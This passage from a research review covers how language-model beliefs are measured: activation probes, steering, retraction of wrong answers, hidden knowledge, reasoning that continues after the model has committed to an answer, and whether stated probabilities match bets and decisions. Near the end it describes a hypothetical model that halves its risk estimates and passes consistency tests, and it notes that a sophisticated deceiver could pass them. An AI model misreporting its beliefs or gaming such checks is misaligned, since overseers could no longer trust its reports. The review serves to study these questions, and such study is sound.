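| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three probes trained on cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the model uses its direction. A strong effect doesn't establish that a direction represents truth either, because the direction in the last row came from a probe that was poor at recognising truth overall. It may have worked here because true Spanish statements are also likely ones.

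Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a stricter control. They compare how much a shift changes the probability of the correct word with how much it changes the probability of a random word of the same length, so a general disturbance to the output doesn't count. Even then, changing a model's verdict on a statement shows only that the direction affects its answers to direct questions, not that the direction guides how the model uses the fact elsewhere.

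Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's representation of a premise toward "false" along a probe direction, then used the same direction to score a claim that followed from the premise. The claim's score fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the model's representation of one statement seems to affect its assessment of another. They did not measure whether the shift changed what the model wrote.

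### Taking back a wrong answer

Unprompted behaviour is a better test. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied when models take back wrong answers without being asked. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that three small models could recognise as wrong when questioned separately, then let the models continue writing after each answer. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions.

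When the models gave a wrong answer, they might have represented it internally as wrong without saying so, or they might have represented it as correct. Yang and Jia trained probes on right and wrong answers from unrelated quizzes, then applied them at the end of each model's answer. The probe scores predicted whether the model would retract an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct.

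They then shifted the activations at the last token of the answer:

new activations = old activations ± *αv*

Here *v* is the average activation for correct quiz answers minus the average for incorrect ones, and *α* sets the size of the shift. Shifting toward "incorrect" made the models take back over 70% of their answers, while shifting toward "correct" made them take back almost none. The shift also changed whether they kept writing after an answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally stopped right after its answer 74% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when shifted toward "incorrect". Instead, it often added details such as a birthplace, which it could check its answer against.

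Yang and Jia conclude that the models briefly believed their wrong answers. If so, the probe and the model's separate answer about Clinton's birthplace could both correctly reflect what the model believed at the time. On the fragmentation view, naming a politician and giving a birthplace are two elicitation conditions, and the information that would correct the answer is available only in the second. As with two-hop questions, the model has to recall a further fact to notice the error.

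The direction could instead represent a tendency to doubt an answer, which isn't quite the same as believing it is wrong. The 70% figure covers both correct and wrong answers, so the shift also made models retract some correct answers. However, Yang and Jia found that ordinary measures of uncertainty were much worse at predicting retraction, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. They left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they write, so the low retraction rates don't apply to reasoning models.

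### Statements a model has no view on

A probe that can only output "true" or "false" has to pick one even when the model has no view. A score of 0.5 doesn't solve this, because it could mean either that the model is undecided or that the probe can't read the activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore built a probe with a third label, "neither". To train it, they used statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," with invented names that no model is likely to have learned.

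Their method also examines every token instead of assuming that the last one contains the answer. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia" appears. The method finds the tokens that best indicate a true statement and trains a linear classifier on them. It does the same for "false" and "neither", then converts the three scores into probabilities. A final step, conformal prediction, uses held-out examples to produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the result is inconclusive.

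Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with conformal prediction added. The three-way probe did better, including on topics outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so evidence that a model doesn't represent a claim as true isn't necessarily evidence that it represents the claim as false. A low score from a two-way probe on the 450°F sentence could therefore mean only that the cake model's activations contain little support for the claim.

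The invented names are an imperfect way to represent what a model doesn't know. A probe might learn to recognise strange words, which wouldn't help with an ordinary sentence about a subject the model knows little about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that the names need further checking and suggest using events that happened after a model's training.

### Where probes do better than the model's answers

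There is little reason to use probes if they only reproduce the answers a model gives when asked. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with scores based on a model's output, such as the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. On ordinary questions about science, common sense and factual claims, that probability reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B. A simple method that compared activations with the averages for correct and incorrect answers did about as well, at 0.91 to 0.97.

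The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. For four models, the output scores reached only 0.44 to 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. The models' output often favoured the misconception, but their activations contained information that separated it from the correct answer.

The probe's results could reflect latent knowledge, but the probe may also have learned what TruthfulQA's misconceptions tend to have in common. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length and exact wording as explanations, but probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other sets of questions, with average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models trained to follow instructions.

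Shifting activations along the TruthfulQA direction changed Qwen2 7B's error rate on held-out questions from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while shifting them along random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore makes some use of the information the probe found. But even the most favourable shift left it wrong on more than half of the questions, so reading this information with a probe is much easier than getting the model to act on it.

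## Why a probe and an answer disagree

A probe and an answer can disagree for different reasons, which have different implications for belief. Some researchers take the disagreement as a sign that the model has information that its answer doesn't express. On that view, the cake model's "450°F" would misreport what it believes, and the probe would be the better guide. But the same disagreement can come from an overconfident answer, a badly placed cut-off between YES and NO, or an instruction that the model handles poorly.

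### The evidence for hidden knowledge

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had small Llama and Mistral models answer each question 30 times, then used a probe to choose one of the answers. The probe read the activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On some groups of questions where a Mistral model showed no preference for the right answer, choosing by the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still keep generating a wrong one, perhaps because training rewards likely text even when it is false.

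To compare the two sources fairly, a researcher has to measure knowledge in the same way for both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do this by scoring many possible answers to a question and counting how often a right answer beats a wrong one:

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average *K* than every score based on its output.

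One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, they compared two correct answers with four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Source of the score | "Volvo Buses" | "Volvo" | "BMW" | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
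| Probability of "True" when asked to check it | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher than the best output score's. This is a relative gap, so if the output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

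Gekhman and colleagues call a perfect ranking full knowledge, but it is weaker than belief, because a model can represent one answer as better than another without representing either as true. For example, the probe ranked all the Volvo answers correctly but gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples also raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

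A better prompt can sometimes bring out such knowledge without a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and tested whether they could supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 95% to 98% of facts. For 25% to 33% of the facts, though, they couldn't reliably answer ordinary questions without written reasoning. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Like Lucille, these models needed the right cue, so their failures don't mean that they were concealing anything.

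### Uncertain probes and confident answers

A probe can also do better than a model's answers by being uncertain where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives 95% to a wrong answer and a probe gives 55% to the right one. The probe is correct, but it barely favours the right answer. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, call this confabulation. They use "deception", without implying any intent, only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong.

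*Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?* (Liu et al., 2023) sorts the disagreements for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. "Deception" was common on only one set, where the probes also made many errors. Most other disagreements were confabulation, or arose because probes and answers were accurate on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, its probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. If the probe had simply read a belief that the answers distorted, averaging in the answers should have improved accuracy little.

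Much of the probes' advantage came from calibration. A well-calibrated source is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. GPT-J's probes came close to this, but its answers did so only on the science questions. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had been trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe on two of the three question sets.

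Both models are old, but newer ones show something similar. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on two GLM models that forecast events. The probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than the models stated for both GLM models, but were reliably better at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones for only one of them.

When a probe's estimate is near 50% but the model answers confidently, the simplest conclusion is that the model has no settled view and its answer overstates its confidence. Such an answer can mislead a user, but it isn't a lie under the definition in *Did you lie?*, because the model doesn't believe the answer is false.

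### A threshold in the wrong place

In other cases, the model carries the right verdict through almost all of its processing but doesn't give it as its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The rest differed from a valid conclusion by a single change, such as a negation or two swapped items.

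The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on logical structures left out of the probe's training. The logit margin of YES over NO, which requires no training, reached an AUROC of 0.89, so most of the information the probe found was also present in the model's output. The model answers YES whenever this margin is above zero, and every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

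Suppose two true items have margins of 6 and 5, and two false ones have margins of 4 and 3. All four margins are positive, so the model answers YES to all four and gets two right. But both true items rank above both false ones, so the AUROC is 1. Subtracting 4.5 from every margin gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which makes all four answers correct. The subtraction doesn't change the order, so it adds no information about any particular item.

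Villuri and colleagues chose the number to subtract using 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect for much the same reason. They moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and left the items in a similar order. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, which suggests reasoning adds computation as well as moving the threshold.

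Psychologists separate these two aspects of a judgment with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well someone tells true items from false ones, and the criterion, *c*, measures how readily they say YES. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

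*H* is the share of true items that get a YES, and *F* is the share of false items that do. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says YES to 84% of true items and 16% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. A model that says YES to 98% of true items and 50% of false ones has about the same sensitivity, but a criterion of about −1. Qwen3-0.6B said YES to every item, true or false. Because *z* is infinite at 100%, its sensitivity can't be calculated from its answers alone.

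Under the original prompt, this model gave the same answer to every item, so its answers aren't evidence that it held 600 false beliefs about logic. It is harder to say whether it believed the correct verdicts. They didn't affect its answers under that prompt, so they don't meet the working definition of belief. But after four worked examples they guided most of its answers, which fits the fragmentation view. The model wasn't lying in either case, and its bias toward YES didn't come from training it to please people, because the version without that training already had it.

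Some of the probe's success had little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82, apparently by detecting how plausible the conclusion sounded. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.59, so the model must have used the premises for at least those items.

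### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the logit margin helps to find out why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Probe | Logit margin | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated threshold | High AUROC | High AUROC | Moving the threshold or adding worked examples |
| Concealed verdict | High AUROC | About 0.5 | Reading the activations |
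| Absent knowledge | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Neither of these |

"Concealed" means only that the verdict is missing from the output, not that the model is hiding it on purpose. The problem with Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers was mostly the threshold, and a small concealed part accounts for the difference between 0.89 and 0.96.

A second task produced the third regime. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the correct one for another path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached only 0.54 and the probe 0.58. The model output YES for these too, but it had hardly computed a verdict that this output could misreport. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model had computed some information that only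 partly reached its output.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output. That is true of their logic task, but it doesn't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between a probe and scores from the model's output. They measured that gap with *K*, which depends only on how answers rank, so moving a threshold can't change it. The same is true of the TruthfulQA results of Cho and colleagues, where the output had a much lower AUROC than the probes, because AUROC also depends only on ranking. In both cases, the verdict may be missing from the output, or the probe may have learned something from its labels that the model doesn't use.

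Visible flaws in an answer can also make a probe seem to detect more than it does. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without a probe. This is less of a concern when the answers are short names like "Volvo" and "BMW".

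### Separating a judgment from its expression

A threshold can't explain answers that rank items backwards. When Qwen3-4B had to reply "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. It separated the items almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them, so fixing its answers would require swapping the letters.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, call the model's internal assessment its judgment and the reply it gives its verdict. They wanted to know which of the two changes when an instruction changes. They first trained a linear probe on the model's final-layer activations while it answered "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe's AUROC was 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", it fell to 0.650. Their correction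 works like this:

1. Give the model the same item under two different instructions, and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract one vector from the other. The item is the same, so the difference comes from the instruction.
3. Repeat this for many items and find the few directions in which the differences vary most. There were typically about eight. Together they form the expression subspace, *E*.
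4. Remove the part of the probe's weights *w* that lies in that subspace: *w*′ = (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*.

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model judges an answer correct and −1 if not. The second is 2 if it is about to output "Yes" and −2 if it is about to output "No". Under the ordinary question, an answer the model judges correct gives (1, 2) and one it judges incorrect gives (−1, −2). A probe that adds the two numbers scores them 3 and −3. Under the negated question, the replies swap, so the activations become (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The probe now scores the correct answer −1 and the incorrect one 1, which is backwards. Subtracting each answer's activations under the negated question from those under the ordinary question gives (0, 4) and (0, −4), so the second number is the expression subspace. A probe that uses only the first number scores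 the correct answer 1 and the incorrect one −1 under both questions.

With this correction, the AUROC under the negated question rose from 0.650 to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained directly on that question. The researchers found the subspace without using the negated correctness question, though they did use negated questions about two other kinds of judgment. Training the original probe required labels, but finding the subspace does not.

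To check that they were detecting the model's own judgment and not just the truth, Jang and colleagues also trained a probe on the model's ordinary verdicts. On items where the model contradicted itself when they negated the question, the corrected probe, applied under the negated question, still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. The model seems to have kept the same judgment but failed to express it. This doesn't show that the ordinary verdict was sincere, because a model could give the same false answer in both cases.

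The method would help if the cake model said "No" both to "Is 450°F correct?" and to "Is 450°F incorrect?" If the corrected score stayed the same, that would suggest the model had mishandled one of the questions, rather than changed its view. But the model may form some of its judgment only when asked, since the probe's AUROC rose from 0.741 before the model was asked to judge the answer to 0.812 afterward.

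Training can also change how a model expresses a judgment. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with versions trained further as assistants. Probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers. The further training fixed those answers, but on average it made answers worse when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Training a model on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved its answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages. So when a model's answers improve after training, it may have learned something new or only got better at reporting what it already represented.

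### Larger models and open questions

In the logic task, the threshold problem had disappeared by 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B answered 93.2% of the items correctly, and its margin was nearly as informative as a probe. A probe still gave the right verdict on 63% of the items the model answered wrongly, so the model held some information that its answers didn't reveal. Qwen3-8B scored only 84.8%, because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. When it had to choose between the two, it got 94.3% right. Larger models may therefore still have gaps between what they represent and what they answer, but the cause can change with size. Jang and colleagues found the negation effect in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, and outside researchers usually can't read their activations.

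Yes-or-no tasks make the threshold easy to find because the margin has one natural zero. A question like "How hot should the oven be?" has many possible answers and no single threshold to move, but it can still have a similar fault. Training might have raised the score for "450" after any question about ovens, in which case the model would also favour 450°F for bread, biscuits and casseroles. Asking about those foods would help distinguish a general bias toward 450 from a belief about cakes.

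Gaps do appear outside yes-or-no tasks, as the Volvo example shows. *RepProbe* (2026) had video models count repeated actions, with answers from 1 to 20. A linear probe on the final vector, from which the model produced its answer, gave the count far more accurately than the model did. The model's output layer therefore didn't use information that was available in a form it could use.

### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

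Models that reason before answering can also settle on an answer at a different time than their text suggests. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they used three methods to predict which of four options the model would finally choose: applying a probe, cutting the reasoning short and demanding an answer, and having another model read the text so far.

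On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the reader could tell what the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate, so the written work seems to have helped produce the answer.

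In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading hardly changed. The model's hesitation was sometimes meaningful, though. On a question about Python, the answer the probe rated most likely changed when the model noted that the question specified Python 3. Reconsiderations and similar turns were also about twice as common per step in responses where the probability of the final answer was below 90% at some point.

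Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off three smaller models' reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. In one test, they changed 20% of the numbers in the text. The final answer stayed the same 61% of the time when the changes came before the jump and 95% of the time when they came after it, so the later text had much less influence on the answer.

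Scalena and colleagues found that when a model commits to an answer depends mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where early commitment is most likely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, also found large differences between tasks. Across nine models, the internal signal and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on whether the model had reached the answer, but agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and task.

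An early commitment isn't always a belief. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that its measure tracks the answer a model will eventually give, so a model can commit early to a wrong answer. The probe in *Reasoning Theater* also learned to predict the model's final choice, not what the model represents as true. A model that was going to lie could settle on its lie just as early. When the model has no reason to misreport, early commitment is better evidence that it had a view before it wrote anything, and that its written reasoning is a poor record of how it reached that view. On a hard question, a probe may find no answer at the start because the model hasn't yet worked out what to think.

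## Decisions and bets as evidence of belief

Economists usually infer what people believe from what they choose. Unlike a statement, a bet can lose money, so someone who calls a horse the likely winner but refuses an even bet on it gives others a reason to doubt the statement. Researchers have begun to infer language models' beliefs from their choices too. This fits both interpretationism and Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" standard, under which a belief should help explain behavior.

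But a choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs. Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the standard theory says that testing makes sense when:

*p* × cost of missing the disease ≥ (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless test

A model that puts the probability at 60% would test if it treated the two errors as equally bad, since the expected loss is 0.6 without the test and 0.4 with it. A model that puts it at only 10% would also test if it treated a missed case as ten times worse, since the expected losses are then 1.0 and 0.9. The recommendation alone doesn't distinguish these models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the converse point that nobody can infer a model's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs. Collecting more choices is of limited help. As *Sensitivity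 to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains, expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the choices almost the same.

Researchers can get around this by stating the payoffs in the prompt, or by looking for patterns that should hold whatever the model prefers. When economists ask a person for a probability, the question can change what that person does next. Researchers can avoid this with a model by asking for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another.

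### Betting against a stated probability

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They got each model's probability in two ways, by asking for a number and by comparing the model's scores for "T" and "F". They then showed the model a market probability and asked how much of $100 it would bet, and on which side.

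A model that thinks an event more likely than the market does should bet on Yes, and one that thinks it less likely should bet on No. The right amount depends on the goal. In one version, the prompt told models to maximise the logarithm of their money, which leads to a rule called the Kelly criterion. For a bet on Yes, the share of capital to stake is:

(own probability − market probability) ÷ (1 − market probability)

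With an own probability of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.546, so the model should bet about $18.30.

The models often failed at the easier task of picking a side. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of cases, under either goal or either way of measuring that probability. Some, including the GPT models, bet on the other side more often than not. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been.

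Bad arithmetic doesn't explain this for the stronger models, since GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market had the odds wrong. The bets weren't random either, because a model usually chose the same side under both goals. Learning from the market price doesn't explain them either. A forecaster who starts at 60% and moves toward a market at 45% should still bet on Yes, unless the new estimate falls below 45%.

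More seriously, the recorded probability may no longer have been the model's estimate when it bet. The model was told to form an estimate before betting and was allowed to reason, so it may have reached a different number. Pal and colleagues' published sample prompt also illustrates the Kelly rule only with a bet on Yes. If that example nudged models toward Yes, their bets would agree with each other and conflict with their recorded probabilities, as they did. The models are also old, so the 79% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

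Bets can also test a set of probabilities without anyone placing them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, a trader can combine bets at those odds into a Dutch book, which makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with one question per conversation. In an especially incoherent case, the answers were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other. Suppose a ticket on each outcome pays $1 if that outcome happens. A trader could buy tickets on the first two for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a ticket on the combination for 81.67 cents, and keep the 3.34-cent difference, because the payouts cancel out whatever the stock does.

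The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. It rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherent answers may not reflect what a model believes and needn't be accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

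### Whether an action reveals more than the report

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing a model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision about the same patient. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect everything the model has worked out about whether the patient is ill. Once someone knows that probability, learning the decision shouldn't help them predict the illness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues call this property sufficiency.

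In an invented example, a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of being ill, then sends half of them for testing:

| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for testing | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Not sent | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The report of 40% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients are ill. But the model sent three times as many ill patients for testing as it left out. If it had chosen by tossing a coin, about 40% of each group would have been ill. Something that distinguished sicker patients from healthier ones must have guided its decisions, and the report left that out. Predicting 40% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 60% for the patients sent for testing and 20% for the others reduces the error by about 17%, to 0.20.

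A strong dislike of missing cases wouldn't explain this pattern. It could lead the model to test more of the patients it rates at 40%, but not to pick out the ones who are really ill. Ordinary risk aversion wouldn't explain it either. But a preference about the patients themselves could. If the model preferred to test older people and they were ill more often, its decisions would carry extra information even if its reports left nothing out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues exclude this possibility by definition. In their framework, preferences can depend only on the action and whether the patient is ill, and anything else in the choices that tracks illness counts as belief. Without a limit like this, a suitable preference could explain any set of choices. But because the limit is an assumption, failing the test doesn't prove that a model had a more accurate probability than the one it reported.

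A model that reports random numbers and makes random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues add a second condition, monotonicity. As the reported risk rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are better if the patient is ill. The models they tested could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They test whether, under at least one consistent valuation of these three options, the choices shift in the right direction across five bands of reported risk.

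They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency, but many of the failures were small. On average, knowing the action improved predictions of illness by 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama. In several combinations it didn't improve them at all, though a more sensitive statistical test still found a link. The failures were largest on heart disease, where the average improvement was 16.3%, about the same as in the invented example. Monotonicity held more often. Choices clearly shifted with reported risk in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated monotonicity.

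A model can fail sufficiency by a small amount because it rounds its estimates, which makes its report imprecise but not dishonest. For example, it might estimate 36% for one patient and 44% for another, write "40%" for both, and test only the second patient.

A model can pass both tests while misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it orders a diagnostic test for every patient whose risk it puts above 20%, but halves each estimate before reporting it. Each report still corresponds to exactly one estimate, so the action adds no information beyond the report, and the model still orders the test more often as the reported risk rises. It would look like an honest model that orders the test for anyone above 10%. Its reports would be too low, but that wouldn't show dishonesty, because an honest model can also underestimate risk. Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that passing shows only that some roughly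 rational agent who held the reported beliefs could have made the same choices. They acknowledge that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

### When the prompt states the costs

Halving would be easier to detect if we knew the model's preferences. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) put the costs in the prompt so that each probability implied a single correct action. In one case, a model decided whether to offer academic support to a student who had passed none of their first nine courses. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should have offered support if it put the chance of dropping out at 100 ÷ 1,100 (about 9%) or higher.

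Researchers gave six small models 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five sets of costs, and described each decision in eight equivalent ways, including as insurance, a bet and a trade. Each reply included both a probability and an action, so a conflict between the two couldn't come from answers varying between conversations.

When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Seeing the costs also changed the probabilities they gave by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. A student doesn't become more likely to drop out because dropping out would be more expensive, so these models confused how likely an outcome was with how much it mattered. Both errors would have misled someone who inferred the models' beliefs from their decisions.

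When the models reasoned before answering, the contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% in three of the six. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also trained each model to report its own average probability for a case and choose the action that followed from it. Models trained to answer directly improved throughout, but they still made errors in 16% to 43% of decisions on kinds of descriptions they hadn't seen in training. The training gave the models no feedback on whether their probabilities were right, so it could make a model's actions fit its reports without making either more accurate.

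### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

These tests all take a stated probability as the belief and ask whether the choices fit it. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the stated probability as one more piece of evidence. They assume that a model has a single hidden degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that every response reflects it imperfectly. For a yes–no decision *j*, the equation is:

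logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln[*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]

The values of *α* and *β* depend on the decision and stay the same across cases, while *z* varies. *β* must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a flexible enough formula could reduce any set of answers to one number. If *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. It says yes about 88% of the time when *z* is 0.4 and about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1.

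Smolin and Wilder applied the equation to their cases on kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and social science experiments, with 500 cases in each domain. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case, using three to ask how likely something was, such as a patient having the disease, and 13 to ask for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, they told the model in one prompt to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, in another that a missed case was four times as bad as a needless screening, and in a third they offered it a bet that would win four points or lose one. All three prompts imply a 20% threshold.

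The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Stronger models, whose responses were easier to predict, came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even when the decisions came from a domain and a type of description not used to fit the equation. Weaker models' decisions were much harder to predict there.

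The hidden number could measure something other than belief, such as how alarming a case sounds, but adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions. It should have improved them if alarm and belief affected the decisions separately. Smolin and Wilder also ran their own version of the sufficiency test and found that, for highly capable models, the decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond the inferred *z*, less than 5% on their measure. The failures that Yamin, Tang and colleagues found may therefore come partly from relying on a single imprecise report. For the best models, though, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

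The matched decisions also showed framing effects, which are differences in choice caused by how a prompt describes the same problem. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to answer yes when the prompt called the decision a bet. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to following the stated thresholds in all three versions. Smolin and Wilder don't assume that a framing effect is irrational, because an agent that dislikes risk might want better odds before betting. A model that gives a probability of 60% but refuses a bet that would be favourable at 60% can still be predictable if it always requires the same extra margin, and one degree of belief could then explain both answers.

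A report and a decision can also disagree because different reasoning came before each. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had just written.

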